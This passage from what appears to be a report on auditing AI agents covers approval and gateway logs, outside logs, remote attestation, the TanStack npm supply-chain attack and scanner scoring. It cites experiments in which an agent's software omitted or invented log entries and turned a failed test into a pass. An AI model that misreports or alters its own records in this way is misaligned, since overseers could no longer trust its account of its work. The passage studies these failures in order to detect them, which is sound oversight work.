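| C | A delivery to a press address, a confirmation in the chat window, and a complete grant log with no matching grant | That email broke the policy, so the claim about March is false |
| D | An email with no grant named in the agent's log, and a gap in the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

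In state B, the server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. Three separate systems wrote the logs, so a false entry in one of them would probably have caused a mismatch.

The confirmation logged by the chat window in state C doesn't prove that a person approved the email, although the firm might argue that it does. The chat window is part of the agent's own software, so the entry shows only that the software recorded a confirmation under somebody's account. A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict is only that the email broke the policy, and the user may well have meant to send the document.

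In State E, an extra record makes the auditor less certain. The agent's log has a valid signature, and an auditor who saw only that log might think it was complete. But the gateway's record shows a fourth email from the agent's account that isn't in the log. The agent may have sent it by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out, the auditor would need the gateway to record which program sent each email.

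### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues draw three conditions from the case. Their proofs rest on the two-worlds argument described earlier.

The first condition is **coverage**, meaning an independent record has to include every action. To support Patel's answer, the auditor could check the gateway's April log and the agent's log against each other. This would find the 184th email, which the agent sent but didn't log, and any email that the agent logged but never sent.

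If the agent could have sent an unapproved email without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". The gateway must therefore be the agent's only way out. An agent with shell access, for example, might be able to upload a document to a website instead of emailing it.

Second, the **approval** has to match the exact details of the action. Suppose an approver agrees to send the April summary to the client, but the agent attaches a different client's file. If the approval log contains only a name and a time, an auditor can't tell from it which file was approved. A log that also included the recipient and the approved attachment's hash would show the mismatch.

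People need not approve emails one at a time. Zhao and colleagues defend batch approvals, partly because constant requests may encourage people to click without thinking. They also admit that no grant shows what the approver understood. Check 7 covers whether a person approved each email. Good records can show that, but not whether the person read the email first.

The auditor has to test completeness separately from integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were written. Many systems protect integrity with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. But an email that was never logged leaves no broken link. The firm could also delete an entry and rebuild the chain without being detected, unless an outsider holds an earlier hash to compare with the new chain.

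In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's own software omit or invent part of its log in 28 runs. The hash chain kept by that software flagged none of these runs, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

### How well does an outside log work?

Those 28 runs were an easy test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the rules for comparing the two logs before the runs and used agents that ran on another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

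The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing. A developer who used SWE-agent could honestly answer yes to check 8 and be wrong.

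Reading the log more carefully is a poor substitute. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, a majority of three human readers identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One language model did better, with 49% and 5%. Patel reasonably gave "read the April approval log" as a basis for her answer, but these results suggest she could easily have missed a careful alteration.

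An outside log can also be incomplete. The one in this study recorded the agent's traffic with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. Recording only the traffic would not have been enough. In one experiment, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the traffic log also showed a pass. The program log revealed the change in all 11 cases because it included each test program's exit code. But it did not include the program's full output, so some changes to the last output of a run would have gone unnoticed.

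Whoever keeps the outside log also has to be honest. Dai and colleagues checked their own log against the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched exactly. An auditor of the document agent could ask for the same copies, but they would show only what the model asked to send, so the auditor would still need the gateway's record of what left the firm. The study covered only five agents and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it doesn't establish how well the method works for an agent that runs all month.

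### Remote attestation and private source code

Remote attestation can answer check 9 even if the firm would lie to a live query, because the evidence comes from protected hardware. But if the code is private, the customer can't calculate the expected hash and has to get it from the developer. A match then shows only that the server loaded something with that hash.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running the audit inside a trusted execution environment as a way to learn more without seeing the code. The hardware isolates this environment from the rest of the machine and from its operators.

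The developer supplies the source code, the build settings and any supporting material, such as a mathematical proof about the code, all of which stay private. The audit settings, such as the scanner's list of rules, are public. The audit program must also be public so that the customer can calculate its hash and confirm that the hardware measured the genuine program rather than a doctored copy.

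The auditor runs its tools and produces a list:

$$d_{\text{audit}} = (h_{\text{source}},\; h_{\text{settings}},\; h_{\text{support}},\; \text{audit settings},\; \text{results})$$

Each $h$ is a hash of private material, with $h_{\text{settings}}$ standing for the build settings. The hardware then signs a report containing a hash of this list. A second public program, also in a trusted execution environment, builds the software from the same source and gets a signed report on this list:

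$$d_{\text{build}} = (h_{\text{source}},\; h_{\text{settings}},\; m_{\text{build}})$$

Here $m_{\text{build}}$ is the measurement of the finished program. The customer checks both signatures, then checks that the two lists contain the same $h_{\text{source}}$ and $h_{\text{settings}}$. Finally, the customer compares $m_{\text{build}}$ with the running server's measurement from remote attestation. If everything matches, the server is running a program built from the source code that the auditor examined.

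The customer sees only hashes, measurements, the audit settings and the results. This keeps the source code private as long as nobody can guess it. A long program is safe, but an agent's settings file might contain only a few yes-or-no choices, and someone could hash every combination until one matched.

Imamura's prototype runs the scanner Bandit on a Python script and produces the signed report, but it omits two parts of the design, the build and the customer's checks.

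Even the full design would prove only which tools were run, with which settings, and what results they gave. Bandit missed most of the flaws in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, so badly flawed code could still come with a genuine report that Bandit found nothing. A developer could also run several audits and show customers only the best one. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the settings they require instead of accepting whatever result the developer offers.

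The audit may also miss code that arrives later. Because the document agent fails check 6, it could fetch a new version of an MCP server after the audit, and the signed reports would remain valid.

Another problem is physical access. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that current hardware uses to sign its reports. Someone with those keys can forge a report. A developer should therefore not host the machine that audits its code, and Imamura suggests that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host it instead.

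### Valid signatures on malicious packages

An attack in May 2026 showed how genuine evidence can accompany harmful software. It hit TanStack, an open-source project that publishes JavaScript packages through the public registry npm. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker proceeded in three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's automated workflows ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
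2. That code planted altered files in a cache, which the workflow for official releases later loaded.
3. During a release, the planted code read a temporary credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages under TanStack's name.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. One of the affected packages has more than 12 million downloads a week.

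Each malicious version came with a valid signed statement about its origin. The statements correctly named the build service, the source repository and the release workflow, so a customer who checked all three would have found nothing wrong. But they didn't show that the packages contained what TanStack's developers meant to publish.

Several reports, including one in Infosecurity Magazine, described the statements as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA says this is wrong, because npm's built-in system reaches only Level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another. SLSA has an interest in defending its higher level, but the details support its correction, because Level 3 forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and this attack did that. SLSA also accepts that Level 3 wouldn't show whether the source code was malicious.

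Other evidence could have revealed the problem. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, so an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed them within minutes. An independent party could also have built the same source code on separate machines and compared the results, since a poisoned build would usually differ from a clean one.

The attack was one of several. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten more malicious versions from August, all with valid statements of origin. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another compromised package in September. If the document agent had used such a package, remote attestation could have proved that the server loaded it.

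### When an intact record covers only part

A record can also be genuine and harmless but cover less than its reader thinks. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this problem at the company that fetched public web pages and calculated their hashes. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount. The software probably hashed only the first part of those pages.

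Such a hash is correct, and the company could sign it, have an outsider witness it and calculate it inside protected hardware. The hash would then rank at the top of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for how hard evidence is to falsify, but it would still provide no evidence about the rest of the page.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to have a separate statement of its scope: whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what the record leaves out and why. Without that statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record covers.

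The April approval log could have the same fault. Suppose the export stops after 150 entries, although the agent sent 183 emails. The file's hash would still match, and every entry might show a proper approval. With a scope statement of "150 of 183 emails, export incomplete", the auditor would know that 33 were missing. But whoever writes the statement has to notice first that the export is incomplete, so comparing the number of log entries with the gateway's count is worthwhile.

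### What each method could settle for the document agent

The table uses the narrower versions of the four questions, and it assumes that different people run the gateway and the agent.

| Method | 7. A person approved every external email in April | 8. The April log lists every email the agent sent | 9. Production matches the scanned files | 10. Someone has tested the shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
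| Document | No | No | Only for a past date, such as the day of release | Yes, if an outside record confirms the date and time |
| Live query | No, but it may reveal another way to send email | No, for the same reason | Yes, for that moment, if the firm isn't faking the reply | No |
| Behavioural test | No, but it may show that the agent can bypass approval | No, but it may show that the log misses a route | No | Yes, if the auditor watches the test |
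| Outside record | Yes, with complete delivery and approval logs | Yes, if every email must pass through the gateway | Partly, if the hosting company logs each change | Yes, if it shows the stop and the reason |
| Remote attestation | No | No | Yes, for what the server loaded | No |

To check Patel's answer, the auditor should start with the gateway's log for April. If it shows 184 emails from the agent and the complete approval log covers only 183, her "yes" is false. If it shows 183, the auditor still has to match each email to an earlier approval of the same recipient and content. If they all match and no email could have bypassed the gateway, the tool can change the result for April from "attested" to "pass".

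## How much confidence should an attested finding carry?

Patel's yes for April stays "attested" until an auditor has matched the logs. Customers will often read the report before then and need to know how much weight to give that word. If a tool printed a percentage next to it, as scanners do with their own findings, that one number would mix up several different things.

### Severity, confidence and certainty

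Severity is how much harm could follow if the control were missing. It is high for check 7, where the approver may be the last safeguard. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports the finding, and it is low for check 7, because the only evidence so far is Patel's answer.

Patel's own certainty is a third, separate matter, since she may feel completely sure and still be wrong. The survey of defence contractors suggested that less confident respondents may even be more accurate.

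A respondent's doubts are more useful than expressions of certainty. If the respondent answers "I think so, but the Friday job runs on another system," the auditor knows where to look. Adding "I'm certain" doesn't help the auditor, because a liar would say it too. A tool should therefore lower its confidence in an answer when the respondent expresses doubt, but not raise it when the respondent expresses certainty.

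Firmis, a scanner for AI agents' code and settings, rates severity and confidence separately. According to Firmis' *Security Model*, whoever writes a rule sets its severity by the harm the threat would do if it were real. Confidence is a score from 0 to 100, with three tiers: "suspicious" up to 54, "likely" from 55 and "confirmed" from 80. A finding can therefore be critical in severity but only "suspicious" in confidence.

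One example rule in Firmis's *Built-in Rules* looks for memory tools that carry out stored instructions without the user's approval. Firmis rates it critical because an attacker who planted an instruction in memory could keep influencing the agent in later sessions. The rule needs a confidence of only 50 to report a match, which falls in the weakest tier. The rule for reading AWS credential files is one step lower in severity but needs 80. The low threshold seems reasonable for such a dangerous flaw, but it conflicts with Firmis's statement that critical findings come from rules with high thresholds.

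Severity should affect how much evidence an auditor looks for. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, a US regulator, requires more evidence as the risk associated with a control increases. Because check 7 matters so much, Patel's yes should be among the first answers an auditor tries to corroborate.

### How a scanner arrives at its percentage

Each Firmis rule contains one or more text patterns, and each pattern has a weight from 0 to 100. Suppose a rule has $n$ patterns and $m$ of them match a file. Firmis' *Detection Engine* calculates the confidence from the average weight of the matches, $\bar{w}$, and the highest weight among them, $w_{\max}$:

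$$\text{confidence} = \max\left(\frac{m}{n} \times \bar{w},\; w_{\max}\right)$$

The scanner reports a finding if the result reaches the rule's threshold. In Firmis's example, a rule that looks for stolen data has a threshold of 70. Plenty of harmless code calls `fetch()`, which makes web requests. That call has a weight of 35, so the scanner doesn't report it on its own. A suspicious web domain has a weight of 85, which is enough by itself.

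The formula can't make a rule require several weak signals together, although Firmis's documentation says it can. The fraction $m/n$ is at most 1, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the first term is never bigger than the second. The confidence is therefore always the weight of the strongest match. If `fetch()` appears together with a pattern of weight 40, the documentation gives the score as about 37, but the formula gives 40, and ten more patterns of weight 40 wouldn't change it. The software may not follow its documentation, but users have only the documentation to interpret the score with.

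Firmis then multiplies the score by 0.15 for files ending in .md or .txt, except when the rule looks for passwords and keys. This prevents false alarms from pages that explain attacks, but agents often take their standing instructions from such files. One rule gives invisible characters that could hide an instruction a weight of 95, with a threshold of 50. In a Markdown file they would score about 14, so the scanner would drop the finding.

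A weight can be a sensible expert judgement without being a probability. For *We Benchmarked 10 Agent Security Scanners Across 42 Repos* (2026), Firmis ran its rules on 42 public code repositories and had a language model judge the findings. The rules alone produced 3,898 findings, with a precision of 2.6%. Firmis's access, memory and credential rules have thresholds between 50 and 85. If the scores were probabilities and the other rules had similar thresholds, at least half of the findings should have been real.

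In a second stage, a language model reviewed each finding in context. This left 139 findings, and the judge accepted 93 of them (66.9%). Firmis sells that second stage, so it gains from a large contrast with the first. It also doesn't break the results down by score, and findings scored 95 may be far more reliable than the average.

A report might show "90" beside a Firmis finding and "90" beside Patel's yes. The scanner's 90 is a weight someone assigned to a piece of text. Patel's would have to be the chance that staff really approved the emails, which depends on how often firms without the control say yes. A higher score also means a problem is more likely for the scanner but less likely for Patel. To put the two on one scale, someone would have to check samples of findings and answers at each score and count how many were right. Until then, a label that describes the evidence is less misleading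 than a percentage.

### A manager's word in a financial audit

Financial auditors have long had to judge how much to rely on people's statements. Managers give them "written representations", such as a signed statement that the company has no unrecorded transactions. Under the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of International Standard on Auditing 580 for the UK and Ireland, these are necessary evidence, but they are not sufficient on their own for any matter they cover.

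The PCAOB's standard likewise doesn't let an auditor conclude that a control is effective from staff members' answers alone. An auditor who followed this rule couldn't pass check 7 based just on Patel's answer, however honest she seemed.

AS 1105 also ranks evidence in general terms:

- A knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than an internal one.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through somebody else.
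- Original documents are more reliable than copies.

For example, the mail gateway's log is weaker evidence if Patel forwards it than if it comes straight from the gateway's administrator. When a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the standard requires the auditor to find out how the company received and handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed the information, or test the controls that should prevent changes.

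An auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same quality. If the three approvers also say yes, the auditor has four answers instead of one, but none of the four people would know about an email that never reached the approval service. Watching the approvers work would be better, although AS 1105 notes that an observation covers only the time when it takes place and that people may behave differently when watched.

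Sometimes an auditor has little evidence beyond the attestation itself. PCAOB's *Management Representations*, an archived standard, gives the example of a company that plans to close a line of business. The auditor may find few records of the plan and so obtains a written statement of what management intends. If the audit tool asked whether the firm will have an approver on duty over Christmas, Patel's answer might likewise be the best evidence available, though it would still be weak.

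Under the same standard, managers' refusal to put their representations in writing is ordinarily enough for the auditor to decline to give an opinion or to withdraw. A respondent who says yes on the phone but won't let the tool record the answer should worry an auditor for the same reason.

Auditors don't always follow these rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* lists "only performing inquiries" among the deficiencies that inspectors have found in auditors' responses to fraud risks.

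### What different depths of AI audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems:

| Level | Time | Main evidence | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some private information, and company statements taken largely at face value | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
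| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Mostly direct evidence, such as repeating some of the company's own tests | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
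| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

An unchecked questionnaire falls below AAL-1, because even AAL-1 involves the auditor testing the system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 immediately achievable, AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 currently infeasible.

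The sample conclusions are a good model for any audit report because each one includes its limits. Without claiming that the company is safe, an auditor at AAL-1 might write that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An auditor at AAL-2 might write, with the same restraint, that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment.

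The levels are too coarse for the document agent, though. Each level describes a whole audit, but a report on this agent mixes settings that a scanner has read with answers that nobody has checked, so each finding needs its own label. The audits are also far too expensive for a small firm, with a rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 alone.

### Who could have changed the record?

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by asking who could have tampered with it without detection. Their scale has four levels:

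| Level | Kind of evidence | Tampering that it newly makes detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | None |
| 1 | Logs that the agent's provider controls | The agent edits its own record |
| 2 | Signed records, with hashes that an outside witness holds | The operator, host or provider changes a record after the witness has its hash |
| 3 | Records produced inside hardware that supports remote attestation, or with a mathematical proof of what the model computed | The provider invents a record before the witness gets its hash |

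Each level also detects everything the levels below it detect, so the four form a ranking. None detects a compromise of the hardware's root of trust.

Levels 2 and 3 differ in timing. Patel's record includes a hash of the April approval log, taken on 4 May. If an outsider holds that hash, the firm can't change the log after 4 May without detection, but someone could have changed it before then. To reach level 2 for all of April, the approval service would have had to send signed entries and hashes to a witness throughout the month, which the firm can't arrange afterwards.

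Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scale for agents' records, so it has no entry for a person's answer to a questionnaire. Such an answer fits best at level 0, since the audited party writes it and nothing ties it to the events. Signing the answer and giving its hash to a witness shouldn't raise it to level 2, because the level has to describe the evidence about the emails, not how well Patel's answer is protected from alteration.

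A level 3 record can still cover only part of what happened, like the hashes of the cut-off web pages.

### The weakest link

When a conclusion rests on several records, as it often does, Ghanem and Al-Bander give the evidence as a whole the level of the lowest "load-bearing" record, meaning one that the conclusion depends on. The claim about April's emails depends on the gateway's log and the approval log. If the gateway's log is at level 2 and the approval log is at level 1, the evidence is at level 1. Patel's yes doesn't lower it to 0, because the conclusion no longer depends on her answer.

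They apply the same rule to the audit as a whole. They grade it from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor ($P$), how little technology the auditor shares with the system under audit ($S$), and the evidence ($E$). The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor that uses the same AI model as the audited system and relies on that system's own account gets 3 for $P$ but 0 for $S$ and $E$, so the overall grade is 0. They argue that someone who wants an undeserved good result will attack whichever axis is weakest.

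On the shared-technology axis, $S$ can't exceed 1 if either side won't disclose its components, because Ghanem and Al-Bander hold that "unknown is not independent". Suppose the auditor uses a language model to match emails with approvals, and the firm won't reveal which model its document agent runs on. The two models could be the same and misread the same attachment in the same way.

### Does self-attestation catch nothing?

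Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model to estimate the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the system itself missed. According to their model, self-attestation has a 0% chance. The calculation multiplies three factors:

$$\text{detection} = d(P) \times c(S) \times g(E)$$

Here $d$ is the chance that the auditor reports a fault it has caught, and $c$ is the chance that it catches the fault, which depends on how much technology the two sides share. The last factor, $g$, is 1 if the evidence is good enough to show that kind of fault and 0 otherwise.

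The paper's example is an agent that checks invoices and writes a monthly report on its own exceptions. It scores 0 on all three axes. The paper sets $d$ to 0 for self-review, so the result is 0% without any calculation. The paper also tries a $d$ of 0.2 for self-review, but the result here would still be 0% because every fault in the model requires evidence of at least level 1.

So the zero follows from the assumptions and is not a measurement. It also fits a person's answer badly, because the model leaves out what human reviewers discover for themselves. When the tool asks Patel about April, for example, she might open the log, find an email that nobody approved and say no. Printing "0%" beside her answer would be as misleading as printing "90".

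### What a minimum throws away

Taking the minimum of the three grades discards information. In the same model, an internal team that uses different technology from the agent's and has level 3 evidence is graded (1, 3, 3). A regulator-appointed auditor that also uses different technology but has only the provider's logs is graded (3, 3, 1). Both audits get an overall grade of 1, but the first has a 51.6% chance of reporting the fault it is worst at finding, while the second has no chance of reporting its own, because a provider's log can't reveal that an operator rewrote it.

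Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this objection. Their answer is to publish all three grades and treat the minimum as a summary. They also compared the minimum with other summaries across all 64 combinations of grades. Averaging the grades overstated an audit's assurance relative to the model in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for the minimum. Multiplying them overstated it in 16% but understated it in 34%, compared with 23% understated by the minimum. They keep the minimum partly because readers can see at once which axis is weakest.

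These percentages come from the same assumed values and are sensitive to them. With the $d$ of 0.2 for self-review, the average ranks audits by their worst case better than the minimum does. The stronger argument for the minimum is that if a conclusion needs both logs, a forged approval log invalidates it no matter how good the gateway's log is. A tool that shows each log's level as well as the minimum loses very little information.

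### Should a good track record count?

Under the FRC's standard, even reliable written representations do not change the nature or extent of the other evidence that the auditor must obtain. This suggests giving Patel's next answer the same level as a stranger's, even if auditors have checked ten of her earlier "yes" answers and found all ten true, though that seems unfair.

Bayes' rule supports some of this strictness. How much Patel's yes should count depends on how often she says yes when the control is missing. If the firm had the control in all ten cases, her record doesn't show this, since someone willing to lie about a missing control would also have said yes ten times.

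Her past admissions are more useful. Suppose a customer considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for how often Patel says yes when a control is missing, which gives an average of 50%. Auditors then find two cases in which the firm lacked a control and Patel said so, which lowers the estimate to 25%. If she says yes 98% of the time when a control exists, and the customer starts with a 50% chance that the next control exists, her yes raises that probability to 80%, compared with 66% without those two cases.

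A customer may fairly use that gain, but it shouldn't raise the evidence level. The level describes how hard the evidence would be to falsify, and Patel's honesty last year doesn't make this year's answer any harder to falsify. She may also know less about the new question. And if a good record led to less checking, a dishonest firm could answer the easy questions truthfully and then lie about an important one.

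A bad record is a reason to question a respondent's other answers. Under the archived PCAOB standard, when other evidence contradicts one of management's representations, the auditor should reconsider whether to rely on the rest. A track record is probably most useful for deciding which answers to check first, though respondents with good records should still get some random checks.

### Assigning a level to Patel's answer

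The following procedure combines these ideas. No standard prescribes it as a whole, so each step includes a note on what comes from a published source and what is a proposal.

1. **Start at level 0.** AS 1105 supplies the reason, since inquiry alone can't show that a control works. Placing a person's answer on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale is a proposal. Severity and the respondent's stated certainty go in separate fields.
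2. **Raise the level only for named corroboration.** The tool records which evidence it has, who wrote it, who could have altered it and how the auditor got it. The weakest-link rule comes from Ghanem and Al-Bander, and the preference for obtaining evidence directly comes from AS 1105. Treating a log with an unknown writer as level 0 is a proposal modelled on the cap for undisclosed components.
3. **Limit the finding to its stated scope.** Ghanem and Al-Bander require this for every important record. AS 1105 adds that results from specially selected items don't extend to the rest, so 20 emails chosen because they looked suspicious can't stand in for all 183.
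4. **Withdraw the finding as a guide to the present when it gets old or the system changes.** Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Firmis' *Finding States & Grades* describes a similar rule for risks that someone has decided to accept: the acceptance lapses after a time or when the version changes. Applying this to attestations, and keeping the finding for the period it covered, is a proposal.
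5. **Investigate any contradiction.** AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve conflicts between pieces of evidence and consider what else they affect. Returning the claim to level 0 in the meantime is a proposal.

For check 7, the procedure might run like this, if the agent cannot edit either log and no outside witness holds their hashes:

| Date | Event | Level | What the report can state |
|---|---|---|---|
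| 4 May | Patel says yes | 0 | Patel states that staff approved all 183 external emails in April |
| 11 May | The auditor obtains the approval log directly from the approval service | 1 for the listed emails, 0 for "every email" | The log shows approvals for 183 emails; nobody has checked whether there were others |
| 18 May | The gateway's log shows the same 183 emails, all with matching approvals, and the auditor confirms that the agent has no other way to send email | 1 | Staff accounts approved every external email in April, unless someone who runs the systems altered the logs |
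| 20 May | The firm installs a new release | 1 for April, none for the new release | The April result stands; approval under the new release is unknown |

On 18 May the result changes from "attested" to "pass", but the level stays at 1, because the people who run the two systems could still have changed the logs. That may satisfy a customer who trusts the firm's IT team, but one who suspects the whole firm would want level 2. The firm could start sending hashes to a witness in time for June.

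If the gateway's log had instead shown 184 emails on 18 May, the claim would have gone back to level 0 while the auditor investigated the extra email. A person using the agent's account might have sent it, in which case Patel's answer could still be right. If the agent sent it without approval, her answer was wrong, and the auditor should recheck everything else she attested, starting with the most severe checks.

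## Should an attestation be allowed to move the grade?

A customer comparing twenty vendors may look only at the grade and not at the labels and evidence levels behind it. The tool's designers therefore have to decide how an unverified yes should affect the grade.

### Four ways to score the same agent

In the ten-check example, a scanner settled six checks from the files, and four of those six passed. The developer answered yes to the remaining four checks, and nobody has verified those answers.

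If the tool counts the four unverified yes answers as passes, the agent passes eight checks out of ten and scores 80%. If it counts them as failures, the agent scores 40%. If it leaves them out, the agent passes four checks out of six and scores 67%, and the report should add that this score covers only 60% of the checks. The tool can also report bounds, from 40% if all four answers are false to 80% if all are true.

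Suppose an A starts at 90%, a B at 80%, a C at 70% and a D at 60%. The same agent then gets a B, an F or a D, depending only on the rule.

Bounds describe the evidence best, because their width shows how much is unverified. But a buyer who sorts vendors in a spreadsheet needs a single number. That buyer will probably take the top of the range, which assumes the developer is right about everything, or the middle, which arbitrarily assumes that half the answers are false.

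### What a lie is worth under each rule

Now suppose the firm has only two of the four controls. Staff approve every external email and production matches the scanned files, but the log misses some actions and nobody has tested the shut-off procedure. A complete audit would find six passes out of ten, or 60%.

The developer knows all this, and can claim all four controls, admit the two gaps, or leave those two questions blank:

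| Rule | Claims all four | Admits the two gaps | Leaves the two gaps blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit each yes | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Count only admitted gaps | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Report bounds, and lower the top for each admitted gap | 40–80% | 40–60% | 40–80% |
| Count all four as failures | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Leave all four out | 67% | 67% | 67% |

When the tool credits each "yes" answer, an honest developer gets the true score of 60%, a D, while one who lies gets 80%, a B.

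A no is usually more believable than a yes, but ignoring every yes and acting on every no would penalize developers for admitting gaps. The honest developer would then have eight scored checks, the six from the files and the two admitted gaps, and would pass four of them, for a grade of 50%. The liar would keep 67%, as would a developer who said nothing. Developers would soon learn to leave awkward questions blank, and the tool would lose its most informative answers.

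To remove any gain from lying, the score must be the same whatever the developer says. Counting all four checks as failures does this, but even an agent with every control in place could then score at most 60%, and the report would list failures that nobody had found. Reporting bounds also works if the tool prints 40–80% for everyone. Leaving the four checks out is the only rule in the table that gives a single number, invents no failures and doesn't reward lying.

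Excluding attestations from the grade keeps a false yes from raising it. But a customer who reads the answers may still prefer a firm with four yeses to one with two, so a dishonest firm has some reason to answer yes falsely.

### Could a penalty do the job instead?

A tool could keep crediting each yes and punish the false ones. Let $G$ be what a firm gains by lying, $p$ the chance that somebody catches it, and $L$ what it loses if caught, including the points it gained. On average, lying doesn't pay if

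$$p \times L > G$$

In the example, the lie gains 20 points. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the loss has to be worth more than $20 / 0.10 = 200$ points to deter the lie. A tool with a 100-point scale can't take away that much. Cutting the liar's score from 80 to zero takes away 80 points, which is enough only if the chance of getting caught is above $20 / 80$, or 25%. At 10%, most of the deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as a cancelled contract or a lawsuit.

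The chance of getting caught is also lower than the chance of an audit. Suppose an auditor visits one firm in ten and tests one of the four answers, chosen at random. Two of the four are false, so half the time the auditor picks a false one. Even if the auditor's test never misses a lie, the chance of getting caught is then 5%, and the loss has to exceed 400 points.

The condition assumes that developers weigh points against risks. Many wouldn't lie for 20 points whatever the odds of being caught, and others give too little thought to a distant penalty. MORSECORP, for example, kept its false score in the government's system for more than two years before correcting it. A penalty also does little to prevent honest mistakes, though it might persuade someone to check the log before answering.

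### Tools that give full or partial credit

Microsoft's Secure Score, which rates how well an organisation has secured its Microsoft products, gives full credit for some unverified answers. An organisation can mark a recommended action as resolved by another company's software or some other safeguard and get all the points for it, although Microsoft warns that it cannot see whether the safeguard is complete. An organisation that says it accepts the risk gets no points for that action.

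A self-report can earn a higher score than a measurement of the same level of protection. In an example from Microsoft, an action is worth 10 points if all users have multifactor authentication, and an organisation that has protected 50 of its 100 users gets five. If it had protected the same 50 users with another company's product and marked the action as resolved, it would get all 10.

Microsoft has a reasonable motive, because the score would otherwise be too low for organisations with good security software from other companies. An organisation that uses the score to track its own progress also has little to gain by cheating, although that changes once a manager or customer sees it. On Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, by contrast, a third-party control has no effect on the score.

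TrustLens, a tool from the security company NeuralTrust, rates agents using settings it collects from the companies hosting them. Its score runs from 0 to 100, and higher means riskier. According to NeuralTrust's *Risk & findings*, a failed control adds its full weight to the score, a partly satisfied one adds half, and a passed one adds nothing. A control that TrustLens can't evaluate is marked "unknown" and adds 30% of its weight. TrustLens also reports data completeness, the share of controls it could assess.

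With ten equal weights and a simple average, the document agent's two failures and four unknowns would give it

$$\frac{2 \times 100 + 4 \times 30}{10} = 32$$

This puts it in the "Medium" band (25 to 49), with 60% data completeness. An agent that TrustLens knew nothing about would score 30, also "Medium", so missing evidence wouldn't look like a clean result the way it did for the JavaScript server that scored 0.0.

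But an unknown still counts for less than a failure. NeuralTrust says unknowns usually arise because TrustLens lacks permission to read some settings. If the firm withdrew permission to read the settings behind its two failed checks, both would become unknown and the score would fall to 18, which is "Low". The only sign would be a drop in data completeness from 60% to 40%. NeuralTrust does advise users to investigate a resource with many unknowns before trusting its score. The 30% would be about right if three in ten unknown controls were missing, but if firms can choose what to hide, the true share is probably higher.

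*AgentShield*, an open-source scanner for Claude Code setups, gives a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. It reduces the weight of some findings according to where they come from. The discounts, as the project's owner affaan-m (2026) documented them, are:

| Source of the finding | Weight |
|---|---|
| Template or documentation example | 0.25 |
| Plugin manifest (a file that declares what a plugin contains) | 0.50 |
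| Optional local settings | 0.75 |
| Exposed password or key, in any file | 1.00 |

A single template file can also lower the score by at most 10 points in each category. *AgentShield* justifies this limit on the grounds that a risky template shows what a repository ships, which may not be what anyone is running.

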